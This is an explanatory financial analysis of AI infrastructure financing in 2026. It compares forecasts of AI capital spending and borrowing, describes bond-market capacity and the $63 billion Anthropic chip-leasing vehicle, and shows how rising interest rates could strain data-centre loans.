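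Pick most likely gave a range of seven to twelve years, and reporters rounded it to ten, which is near the middle. A journalist would have had little reason to invent such an odd range. JRJ's longer article on the debate left out the period, which made Pick's forecast look directly comparable with Roman's $10 trillion over five years.

Pick must have expected annual spending to rise above $1 trillion. At that rate, companies would spend $7 trillion in seven years or $12 trillion in twelve, less than his totals of $10 trillion and $15 trillion. To reach those totals, they would have to spend an average of about $1.4 trillion a year over seven years or $1.25 trillion a year over twelve.

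Morgan Stanley's own analysts expected AI capital spending to rise quickly. On 8 November they kept their forecast that it could reach $1.6 trillion in 2027, according to a Zhitong Finance (智通财经) article that JRJ carried. Pick's $1 trillion figure is lower partly because, in Zhongxin Jingwei's account, it covers only the big cloud companies.

The longer period also changes the comparison with Roman, who expected companies to raise $2 trillion a year. Pick expected them to spend $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. Companies should normally raise less than they spend because they pay for part of their spending from their own cash, so the two forecasts can't both be right for the same group of companies, even though both include a $10 trillion figure.

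The analysts' forecast for 2027 comes closer to Roman's. If spending started at $1.6 trillion and grew 10% a year, it would total about $9.8 trillion over five years. That makes it more plausible that Roman's $10 trillion was an estimate of all AI spending.

Pick expected the investment to add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to American economic growth each year. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 5% to 7% larger than without it. For an economy of roughly $30 trillion, the gain would be worth $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year by the tenth year. That would be a large return for the country on an investment of $10 trillion to $15 trillion, but AI companies and their investors would have to share it with workers and customers. Some of the growth might also come simply from building the data centres.

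### How many shares had already fallen?

AsiaOne reported that most stocks were down by nearly 10%, while EconoTimes reported that 60% of the S&P 500 was in a bear market. Pick's other figures, as reported by Zhongxin Jingwei, help to reconcile these accounts. More than 60% of the shares in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, were 20% below their previous highs, and 85% of those in the S&P 500 were 10% below theirs.

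The fuller version is the most credible because it explains both of the others. EconoTimes probably attached the 60% to the wrong index, and AsiaOne's wording is a loose summary of the S&P 500 figure. The Russell 3000 includes many small companies, whose shares tend to move more than large companies' shares, so it is no surprise that more of its stocks had fallen by a fifth.

The S&P 500 could be only about 3% below its peak while 85% of its shares were down by 10%, partly because the largest companies carry so much weight in the index. Each share is also measured against its own high, which may have come months before the index's high. Suppose an index contains two shares of equal weight. In March one costs $120 and the other $100. By November the first has fallen to $102 and the second has risen to $118. The average price is $110 in both months, so the index has not moved, although the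 first share is 15% below its high.

Pick took the figures as a sign that the market had already had a partly hidden correction. They could equally mean that investors were abandoning most companies and relying on a shrinking number of large ones, which would make Solomon's point about concentration more worrying. Pick was not sure the selling was over, and said the market might need a "clearing event", something that resolves the uncertainty, before it could rally at the end of the year.

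He also named local opposition to data centres as a risk. The United States held its midterm elections on the day of the summit, and AI shares dropped sharply afterwards because investors feared that newly elected governors would make data centres harder to build. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated on 8 November that about 20% of the American projects planned for 2028 could slip to 2029. They thought the market had overreacted, since the main effect would be delay.

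### Were banks and asset managers on opposite sides?

The split that Bloomberg reported, according to summaries by JRJ and Internetua, has some basis. Six of the ten speakers, including Roman and Connaughton, work for asset managers, and five of those six were cautious. Three work for banks, and two of those three were confident. Zhao belongs to neither group, because Citadel Securities makes its money by buying and selling securities for other investors.

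Gray and Pinto are exceptions to the split between banks and firms that invest clients' money. Gray's firm, Blackstone, invests money for clients, much as Bain Capital does, but JRJ discussed him under a heading about Wall Street's investment banks, which made the split look clearer than it was. Pinto works for the largest American bank but expected AI companies to grow more slowly than their share prices implied. Roman is a partial exception, since he found AI deals attractive and wanted more of them.

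The numbers are also too small to prove much. If six of the nine bankers and asset managers were cautious and the type of employer had no effect, at least five of the six would be asset managers more than 20% of the time by chance. The speakers were also not a random sample, since journalists picked them from a much larger group of guests because their remarks made a good story.

A year earlier, the bankers had given the warning themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that at the 2025 summit Solomon thought share prices would likely fall 10% to 20% within 12 to 24 months, and that Pick agreed. They had the same jobs in 2026, so working for a bank cannot by itself explain their optimism. Pick's remark about a hidden correction suggests they may have felt that much of the fall they expected had already happened.

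Views also differed within firms. Vishal Khanduja, head of fixed income at Morgan Stanley's asset management arm, was more guarded at a forum in Shanghai in October than Pick was in Hong Kong. He rejected both the view that AI spending was sustainable and the view that markets were underestimating its risks, and thought the truth lay somewhere in between, according to 齐琦 of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *从"准入"到"价值创造"* (2026). He also warned that a wave of AI debt would raise borrowing costs for companies with weak finances.

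At the same forum, Noriko Chen of Capital Group said AI investment might contain a bubble and about half of the companies might never make a profit. Her view fits the reported split better and matches Jonsson's doubts about adoption. But she advised finding the companies that could keep producing cash, which is roughly what Solomon meant when he told investors to expect failures and diversify.

The two groups differ partly because of the work they do. A bank earns fees when it arranges a share sale or a loan, so a banker has more reason to ask whether a deal can be done today. An asset manager has more reason to ask what the deal will be worth later, because its clients can lose money for years if the price was wrong. Gray's position fits this explanation better than the division by type of firm, because Blackstone had just agreed to help finance Anthropic's chips.

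## Can investors lend AI companies $10 trillion in five years?

Investors probably couldn't lend that much on terms close to those of 2026, but AI companies are unlikely to need it. Roman's estimate of $2 trillion a year is about three times what they borrowed in 2026, which was a record. At the 2026 pace, they would borrow about $3.3 trillion over five years, or $5 trillion if borrowing grew by 15% a year. Even $5 trillion would put them among the world's largest borrowers, and by the autumn lenders were already asking them for higher interest and better protection.

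### How big is the market they would borrow from?

American corporate bonds totalled $11.7 trillion in early 2026, according to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026), which quotes SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. That is close to the $12 trillion in Roman's comparison. The US bond market, excluding mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities, totalled $51.4 trillion in mid-2026, according to SIFMA's *US Fixed Income Securities Statistics* (2026).

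Roman compares one year of borrowing with decades of accumulated bonds, so yearly issuance is a better measure. Gross issuance counts all the bonds that companies sell, while net issuance excludes those that only replace old debt. Only net issuance requires new savings, because investors can put the money repaid on old bonds into the new ones.

American companies sold $775.2 billion of bonds in the first quarter, according to SIFMA's *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2026). They sold $649.6 billion in the third quarter, 13% less than in the second, according to SIFMA's *Key Takeaways for 3Q26* (2026). Gross issuance over the nine months was about $2.2 trillion, an annual rate of $2.9 trillion. Roman's $2 trillion a year would equal about 70% of that.

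Companies had sold $1.93 trillion of US corporate bonds by the end of October 2025, but the stock of these bonds grew by only about $390 billion, or 3.5%, that year, according to SIFMA's *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2025). At least four-fifths of the money raised must therefore have replaced old debt. If Roman's $2 trillion a year were all new debt and all raised in this market, investors would have to add five times as much to their holdings each year as they did in 2025.

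AI companies can also borrow abroad. Corporate bonds worldwide totaled roughly $35 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the OECD, so Roman's $2 trillion is about 6% of the total. Governments, banks and companies together had sold a record $6.61 trillion of bonds in 2026 by late October, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董静, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At that pace they would sell about $7.9 trillion for the full year, and $2 trillion would be a quarter of that.

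### How much did AI companies borrow in 2026?

AI-related borrowers issued $599 billion of debt worldwide in 2026 up to 29 November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to JRJ's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Most of it came from companies with investment-grade ratings (rating agencies consider them unlikely to default). Riskier high-yield bonds came next, followed by loans to heavily indebted companies and private debt.

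The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, puts the total higher, at more than $680 billion by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. The two totals use different definitions, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed includes bonds that companies sell only to large institutions, but leaves out some private placements. Neither total is complete, because private lenders don't have to publish their deals.

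AI's share of new borrowing has also jumped. Borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6% of investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026, according to Fed figures in 樊志菁's Yicai article, *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

To borrow a total of $10 trillion from 2027 through 2031, AI companies would have to increase their annual borrowing by about 40% a year, from roughly $650 billion in 2026 to more than $3 trillion in 2031. That is much slower growth than in 2026, when borrowing more than doubled, but the dollar increases would be much larger. The increase in 2031 alone would be about $1 trillion, more than AI companies borrowed in 2026.

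### How much of the spending needs debt?

S&P's forecast of more than $7 trillion covers six companies over six years, an average of about $1.2 trillion a year, with the annual amount rising over time. EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026) dates the forecast to 3 September. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six companies' negative free cash flow will not recover until 2029. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and spending growth will slow in 2028.

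The cash shortfall is much smaller than the spending. Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. They would need to raise that much from outside that year, before paying dividends or replacing old debt. This is a tenth of Roman's $2 trillion. Brill (2026) adds in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that their debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation had risen by almost as much, $323 billion.

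Borrowers outside the group explain part of the difference, because AI developers, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and landlords who build data centres have much less cash of their own. But Bloomberg's analysts expected the hyperscalers and specialist cloud companies together to spend only about $4.5 trillion over three years, or $1.5 trillion a year. Roman's figure for outside financing is higher than that forecast of total spending, which makes it more likely that he meant total spending.

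If he did, the amount of debt depends on how much of the $10 trillion companies pay from cash or new shares.

| Share paid from cash flow | Share paid from new shares | Debt over five years | Debt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 30% | 10% | $6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 50% | 10% | $4 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 60% | 8% | $3.2 trillion | $0.64 trillion |

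The last row is closest to recent practice at the big companies. FactSet (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that new debt equalled 32% of capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the year to mid-2026, up from 9% in their 2024 financial years. At 32%, AI companies would need to borrow about as much each year for a $10 trillion building programme as they did in 2026.

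But a small shortfall in cash can lead to a much larger percentage increase in borrowing. A company that spends $100 billion and has $70 billion in cash has to borrow $30 billion. If its cash is 10% lower, at $63 billion, it has to borrow $37 billion, almost a quarter more. Companies can therefore ask lenders for the most money just as their business gets weaker.

### How does the money reach a data centre?

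The simplest way for an AI company to borrow is to issue an ordinary bond. The company promises to repay it from all its earnings, and banks collect orders from investors such as pension funds and insurers. According to Brill, Amazon had sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026 by late November, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. Microsoft had sold none. Bloomberg ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy but ahead of France and Britain. The ranking presumably leaves out bonds that governments sell at auction, since the United States is not at the top.

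Private credit lenders usually charge more than bond investors and keep their loans because they would be hard to sell. Chipmakers now help arrange such loans for their customers. In August the chip designer Nvidia announced a partnership with six large financial institutions, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion for the AI industry.

Owners of finished data centres can also borrow against the rent. The owner moves the building and its lease into a separate company, which sells securities and pays investors from the rent. For example, if a building brings in $100 million a year after costs and investors are owed $70 million of that, the income could fall by 30% before the company missed a payment. The main danger is that the tenant leaves or fails before the securities are repaid, so investors look closely at who the tenant is and how long the lease lasts.

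A hyperscaler can get a data centre without borrowing by leasing it from a landlord, who borrows to build it. In return, the hyperscaler promises to pay rent for perhaps 15 years. The landlord's debt is another reason the hyperscalers' cash shortfall understates how much the industry borrows. FactSet found about $820 billion of lease-related commitments at the five big companies that did not yet appear as debts in their accounts. Oracle was the most exposed, with leases of 15 to 19 years that add up to almost three times its planned capital spending for the 2027 financial year.

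The Fed's wider count includes about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that seven companies hold outside the debt on their balance sheets, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started. The total is not directly comparable with debt because it generally adds up future payments at full value. For example, rent of $100 million a year for 15 years adds up to $1.5 billion, but at 6% interest those payments are worth about $970 million today.

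A company can also set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to borrow money, own certain assets and collect payments for them. If the project fails, lenders can normally claim the vehicle's assets but not the other assets of the companies that use it, unless someone has given a guarantee.

### Who lends, and who owes, in the $63 billion Anthropic deal?

Blackstone and three banks announced a deal of this kind on 26 October. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), lenders put money into a new special purpose vehicle, which buys AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom. The vehicle leases the equipment to Anthropic and uses the payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

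The debt has two layers. Senior (first-lien) lenders have the first claim on the equipment, and junior (second-lien) lenders get only what is left. Two people told Reuters that the senior layer is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, which would leave about $19.5 billion for the junior layer (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*).

| Party | What it does | What it risks |
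|---|---|---|
| Special purpose vehicle | Borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them out | Has no other business to fall back on |
| Anthropic | Uses the chips and makes the lease payments | Loses the chips if it stops paying |
| Senior lenders | Lend about $43.5 billion | A loss only if the chips and Broadcom's support both fall short |
| Blackstone and other junior lenders | Lend about $19.5 billion | The first loss if the chips sell for less than the debt |
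| Broadcom | Sells the equipment and supports its value | A payment to the senior lenders if the chips are worth too little |

The banks arranging the senior loans don't intend to keep all of them. In early October, when the plan was for $60 billion, Bloomberg's sources said that banks would sell $42 billion of senior notes to investors. Blackstone would lead the $18 billion junior layer, putting in $9 billion from its own funds and raising the rest from others, according to 李's *博通联手黑石筹资600亿美元，为Anthropic等AI公司铺路算力*. Many of the final lenders may therefore be insurers, pension funds and bond funds not named in the announcement.

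Broadcom's promise, called residual value support, covers an amount equal to the whole senior layer. Reuters described it as effectively a significant guarantee. If Anthropic stopped paying before the vehicle had repaid any debt, and the chips sold for only $25 billion, the senior lenders would receive that $25 billion. If the support works as a full guarantee, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18.5 billion, and the junior lenders would lose everything.

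Junior lenders want a high return for that risk. Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10% (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). If a lender could earn 5% safely elsewhere, a 10% return would compensate it for about a 4.5% chance each year of losing all its money. The rate suggests that Blackstone saw a real possibility of failure but thought repayment much more likely.

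The guarantee makes the senior loan safer than a loan that depends on Anthropic alone, but it moves the risk to Broadcom, which sells the chips. Broadcom records a sale now and may have to return much of the price later. It had also promised up to $29 billion of support in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic, with Blackstone and the investment firm Apollo as lenders. The two promises total up to $72.5 billion. The rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. A guarantor can probably cover one failed deal, but several could fail at once if demand for AI dropped.

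### What stops lenders from lending more?

Most lenders limit how much they will lend to one borrower, however creditworthy. US banking rules generally cap a national bank's loans to one borrower at 15% of its capital, though they allow somewhat more if the loan is backed by easily sold collateral. A bank with $200 billion of capital could lend $30 billion under that cap, less than the senior layer of the Anthropic deal. Bond funds often have caps too. A $100 billion fund that can put no more than 3% of its money in one company's bonds could hold at most $3 billion of Amazon's, even if Amazon offered an excellent rate on its next sale.

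The caps matter more in AI than in most industries because so much of the debt depends on so few companies. A pension fund might own Oracle's bonds, securities that depend on Oracle's rent, and a share in a private loan to one of Oracle's landlords. Each has a different legal borrower, but Oracle's failure would damage all three. America's largest banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

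Lenders can't easily add up these exposures. Mark Habib, head of digital infrastructure at S&P, said in October that there was certainly more debt than the agency could see, as the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (2026) reported in *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债*. He was referring partly to implicit guarantees that big technology companies give to data-centre projects and smaller AI firms. In 信報財經新聞's *AI融資風險丨城堡投資警示* (2026), Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Citadel, described the result as congestion, saying that lenders were unwilling to carry so much risk and that the market had not yet found an effective way to pass it on.

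Credit ratings also limit how much AI companies can borrow. In July, S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Another cut would turn about $117 billion of Oracle's dollar bonds into junk bonds, according to 鲍奕龙's report for Wallstreetcn, *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* (2026). Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so they would have to sell. Amazon's AA rating could come under pressure around 2027 if its profits do not improve or its spending does not slow, but even after a downgrade it would still be far above junk.

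The other big companies have more room to borrow. If the five in FactSet's study earned $800 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation, three years of 30% annual growth, which Brill expects for the hyperscalers, would raise that to about $1.8 trillion. At one and a half times earnings, the upper end of FactSet's range for a typical downgrade threshold, their debt would be $2.6 trillion. They owed about $700 billion in mid-2026, so they could add $1.9 trillion. The real room is smaller because S&P also counts leases and similar commitments. But it's still much more than the cash shortfall Brill expects, which suggests that weaker borrowers face the tighter limit.

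Those borrowers often pledge chips as security, and nobody knows what the chips will be worth in a few years. If a company borrows $7 billion against $10 billion of chips and repays it in equal amounts over five years, it still owes $2.8 billion after three years. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they are worth $5 billion at that point, enough to cover the debt. If they last only four years, they are worth $2.5 billion, which is $300 million less than the debt.

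So far the evidence favours the longer life. FactSet reports that rental rates and resale prices have held up well even for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago, partly because computing power is currently scarce. This dependence on scarcity is a serious weakness in the chips as security for a loan, because the borrower would most likely fail when demand for computing was low, and the chips would then sell for less than they do today.

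Lenders have responded with stricter terms. According to Brill, they now want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, stronger leases and more collateral. These conditions make each loan safer but reduce how much a project can borrow. If the chips might last only four years, the lender in the example would need full repayment within four years to be safe. Leaving interest aside, a borrower that can repay only $1.4 billion a year, as in the five-year loan, could then borrow $5.6 billion instead of $7 billion.

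### What happened in the autumn bond sales?

Investors kept lending to strong companies but charged more. In October they sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily because its growing debt worried them. The cost of insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle also jumped. Some American data-centre developers with investment-grade bonds had to offer yields (the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price) as high as 7.2%.

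Alphabet's €6 billion bond sale on 2 November was a good test of investors' willingness to lend because few companies are safer. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) reported orders of more than €17 billion for seven sets of bonds, almost three times the amount on offer. But *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (东方财富网, 2026) reported that Alphabet had to pay a clearly higher yield than in its previous euro sale in May, and attributed the increase to the recent selling of corporate debt.

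Alphabet had sold €9 billion of bonds in May, and by autumn it needed more money. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reported that Alphabet's capital spending had reached $132 billion in nine months and its quarterly free cash flow had become more negative. In July, FactSet had expected Alphabet to be one of only two companies in its group to avoid free cash flow near or below zero.

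Frequent bond sales can themselves push yields up. If an investor buys a ten-year bond paying 3.5% and the same company offers 4% a few months later, the old bond loses about 4% of its value, because nobody will pay full price for the lower rate. An investor who expects this to happen again has a reason to wait or to demand a higher rate at once. Brill said his firm was keeping money in reserve because it expected prices to fall further as companies competed for capital.

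Alphabet then looked for lenders in smaller markets. On 12 November its first bond sales in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew early orders of about US$5 billion, including some from the banks arranging the deals, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Eight days later it raised C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion), as BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reported. Borrowing in several currencies can save a company money, but it is also a sensible way to reach investors who do not yet hold much of its debt. Alphabet would have less need to reach them if American and European buyers could lend without limit.

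Order books are a weak measure of demand because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for often ask for more than they want. Changes in orders over time are more useful. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in mid-2026, orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March.

AI companies' borrowing shows no sign that lenders pulled back after Roman's warning. The companies issued $80 billion of debt in the first 29 days of November, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, when they issued $115 billion. November's total is still less than half of the roughly $167 billion a month that Roman's estimate requires for five years.

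### Could savings and share sales fill the gap?

In *IG issuance as a share of US nonfinancial corporate debt* (February 2026), the investment firm Payden & Rygel argued that fears about record bond sales were exaggerated. It expected gross issuance of $1.8 trillion in 2026. Because the debt market had grown along with the economy, that was only 12% of all corporate debt, about the same share as in each year from 2012 to 2017.

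This is a fair answer to anyone alarmed by the word "record", but it is little help in judging Roman's $2 trillion. The 12% is a gross figure, and much of it replaces old debt. Banks estimated that companies would have to refinance more than $1 trillion in 2026 (Barnes, 2026, *Surging issuance reflects confidence overcoming uncertainty*). AI companies are mostly adding debt, so they need money that investors are not already lending to companies.

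The growth of the whole bond market is better evidence that such money exists. SIFMA's total of $51.4 trillion was 7% higher than a year before, so investors had added about $3.4 trillion of bonds, most of them from the US government. They could absorb another $2 trillion a year, but they would have to save more, buy fewer government bonds or shares, or bring money in from abroad. Savings are ample in the sense that Solomon meant at the summit, but AI companies would have to pay higher interest rates than today's to attract them.

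Equity can help, and it protects lenders by taking losses first. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion from shares in June, the largest such deal by a listed company, according to FactSet. But only $44.75 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI spending. The other $40 billion was a programme to sell shares gradually, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards.

If AI companies kept borrowing about $650 billion a year, they would need another $1.35 trillion a year to reach Roman's total, equal to sixteen share sales the size of Alphabet's record sale. The stock market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic would cover a small part of that. Share sales are also least useful in a crisis, because if AI shares fell, existing owners would have to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount, just as lenders became more cautious.

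### Is AI borrowing crowding out other companies?

Crowding out happens when one group borrows so much that others have to pay higher interest or go without loans. A manufacturer might plan a factory that should return 6.5% a year. It would build the factory if it could borrow at 6%, but not at 7%. If bonds from data-centre developers yield 7%, investors have less reason to lend to the manufacturer at 6%.

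The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried enough in August to suggest that AI companies issue medium-term bonds instead of so many long-term ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Sebastian Mallaby doubted that AI companies were the main cause of rising yields. He said the market for US government bonds was worth almost $32 trillion, while AI companies were borrowing a few hundred billion. The government was running a deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year, and its borrowing pushed up yields too. He was probably right at 2026 levels of borrowing, but under Roman's estimate AI companies would borrow as much each year as the government.

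Lending volumes do not show much crowding out yet. Cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the increase in world bond sales in 2026. Other borrowers accounted for the rest, so they also borrowed more than the year before. Brill also reports that ordinary investment-grade companies borrowed at less than 0.8 percentage points above the US government's rate, and he concludes that the supply of AI debt had not affected the broader market.

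The spread, the gap between a company's yield and the government's, can stay the same even when AI borrowing raises the company's interest costs. If AI borrowing raises the government's yield from 4% to 4.5% and a food company's from 4.8% to 5.3%, the spread stays at 0.8 points, but the food company pays an extra $5 million a year on every $1 billion it borrows. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, said in October that demand for capital from AI was putting upward pressure on the neutral interest rate, the level that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If she is right, other companies are already paying higher interest rates because of the AI boom, even though their spreads look normal.

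## How could higher US rates, war or a eurozone crisis hurt AI lending?

Higher US interest rates were the most immediate of the three dangers Roman named, because borrowing costs were already rising when he spoke. A wider war in the Middle East would hurt AI lending mainly by pushing rates up further. A eurozone crisis looked less likely in late 2026, but it could make lenders pull money out of American AI projects with no connection to Europe. All three would hurt the weakest borrowers long before they hurt most of the hyperscalers.

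### How do higher rates turn into a bad loan?

Suppose a $10 billion data centre has $8 billion of debt and earns an operating profit of $800 million a year. At 6% interest, the owner pays lenders $480 million a year, and profit is 1.67 times the interest. At 8%, the owner pays $640 million, and the ratio falls to 1.25. The owner can still pay, but profit could now fall only 20% before it no longer covered the interest, compared with 40% at the lower rate.

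The loan can fail even if profit never drops. Borrowers often have to repay a large loan before the project has earned enough to clear it, so they replace it with a new one. If the new lender insists on interest cover of at least 1.5, a higher interest rate reduces the amount it will lend.

| Interest rate | Yearly interest on $8 billion | Interest cover | Most the new lender will lend |
|---|---|---|---|
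| 6% | $480 million | 1.67 | $8.9 billion |
| 7% | $560 million | 1.43 | $7.6 billion |
| 8% | $640 million | 1.25 | $6.7 billion |
| 10% | $800 million | 1.00 | $5.3 billion |

At 8%, the owner can borrow only $6.7 billion to replace $8 billion of debt. If its shareholders won't put in the missing $1.3 billion, it defaults, even though the data centre is full and profitable and the owner is up to date on its interest. Roman's reported remark that some financing arrangements might be hard to sustain after a downturn fits this kind of failure.

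Fixed interest rates delay the harm. An owner who fixed a rate of 6% will pay the same $480 million a year until the fixed term ends in 2031, whatever the Federal Reserve does. A floating rate follows short-term market rates and usually changes every few months. If half of the $8 billion were at a floating rate, a rise of two percentage points would soon add $80 million a year to the owner's interest bill and cut its cover to 1.43.

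Most hyperscaler bonds have fixed rates, while private credit and construction loans often have floating ones. The two-year US government bond yield gives an early indication of what floating-rate borrowers will pay. It was 4.83% in mid-November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Dips to 4.83% After December Hike Bet Peaks* (2026).

Share prices react to interest rates at once, because investors compare the profits they expect from a company with what they could earn on safe bonds. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year would pay about $46 today for $100 of profit due in ten years. If bond yields rise and the investor wants 9%, the same profit is worth $42, a fall of 9%. For $100 due in one year, the fall is less than 1%. AI companies' shares are sensitive to interest rates because much of their expected profit is many years away.

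A fall in share prices can then make the loans less likely to be repaid, because the owner that needs $1.3 billion to refinance its data centre will find it harder to raise the money by selling new shares. Existing shareholders might prefer to let the project fail.

### How far had US rates risen?

On 28 October, six days before Roman spoke, the Fed left its main interest rate at 3.75% to 4%. Two of the twelve voters wanted an immediate rise, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026). By the end of November, traders saw a 99.6% chance of a rise on 9 December, according to Tiarsmith's *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026) reported that traders expected fewer rises in 2027 than before.

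A quarter-point rise would add $20 million a year to the interest on a floating-rate loan of $8 billion, cutting the data centre's cover from 1.67 to 1.6. Few loans would fail because of that, and lenders had already allowed for it in their prices. Some economists thought the Fed would need a much larger rise, which would be more dangerous. In RSM's *Market Minute* (2026), Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the accounting and consulting firm, argued that the Fed had fallen behind on inflation. He forecast one more quarter-point rise in March 2027, but calculated from the Fed's preferred measure of inflation that rates should rise by at least a full point. A full-point rise would reduce the data centre's cover to 1.43.

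Borrowing costs for companies that sell long-term bonds depend more on the ten-year US government bond yield, which the Fed does not set. The yield rose from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.15% on 13 November, then fell to 4.94% by 27 November. It fell even as traders became more confident that the Fed would raise rates, which can happen when investors expect a rate rise to slow the economy and lower inflation later.

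Lower yields would not necessarily make AI loans safer, because the same AI slowdown that lowered them could also cut borrowers' profits. Matthew Hornbach, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said on the bank's podcast that the ten-year yield could fall to about 3.5% by the end of 2027 if AI investment disappointed and the Fed cut rates deeply, Tiarsmith reported. That would be about 1.5 percentage points below his team's forecast. If the data centre's interest rate fell by the same amount, to 4.5%, but weak demand cut its profit by 40%, its cover would drop to 1.33. Lenders would probably also charge an AI borrower more for the extra risk, so its rate would fall by less than the government's.

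### Could the bond market end the boom?

Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, argued in detail that it could. His argument appeared in an October essay for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) published in translation. He called AI a real advance that had produced a bubble with four kinds of excess: prices were too high, too many investors owned the shares, companies had invested too much, and they had borrowed too much.

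In earlier booms, Sharma argued, central banks often raised rates shortly before the crash. This time he expected government bond investors to be decisive because governments owe so much. Investors who distrust a government's finances, often called bond vigilantes, sell its bonds or refuse to buy new ones until the yield rises. If American yields rose far enough, AI companies would struggle to fund their expansion and their shares could collapse.

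Sharma also thought that government borrowing was flattering company profits. The US deficit exceeds 6% of national output, and he calculated that it supports more than half of corporate profits. He used the Kalecki–Levy equation, which in simplified form is:

profits = investment + government deficit + dividends + trade surplus − household saving

When the government spends $100 more than it collects in taxes, someone else receives that $100. Unless households save it or it goes abroad, it ends up as company profit. If bond investors forced the government to cut its deficit, companies could therefore lose sales just as their borrowing became more expensive.

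The equation is true by definition. It shows that the deficit is large compared with profits, but not that profits would halve without the deficit, because companies and households would also change how much they invest and save.

On 2 November, the day before Roman's warning, Sharma extended the argument in a *Financial Times* column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic. He wrote that American rates were probably about as high during the 1990s technology boom, but this time they had risen quickly after roughly 25 years of decline, which had led investors to expect cheap money. AI companies also have to compete for funds with heavily indebted governments, which would have less room to rescue the economy after a crash. He thought bad debts of a few tens of billions of dollars could bring down the whole AI industry. He expected the weakest borrowers to fail first and the trouble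 to take years to spread, as in 2000 and 2008.

Sharma gave his most testable version of the argument in September. According to its summary, *Why America's debt binge is starting to matter* (Sharma, 2026) argues that long-term interest rates could derail the AI boom if they decisively passed 5%. The ten-year yield passed 5% in November but soon fell back, and AI companies kept borrowing heavily. A lasting rise above 5% might still stop lending, but "decisively" is so vague that the prediction is hard to disprove.

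The historical part of the argument is weaker. Sharma wrote that every great boom of the past three centuries ended while financial conditions were tightening. But conditions have also tightened many times without ending a boom, so the pattern is of little use for judging the odds this time.

Sharma was also pessimistic about the rest of the economy, where he thought borrowing was weak and investment was falling. American spending on data-centre construction rose by about 50% in a year, while spending on all other construction fell by 5%. But borrowers outside AI sold more bonds worldwide in 2026 than the year before, and RSM described total demand in the American economy as "torrid". Sharma has shown that AI dominates new building, but construction is only one part of investment, so he has not shown that AI's customers are too poor to pay.

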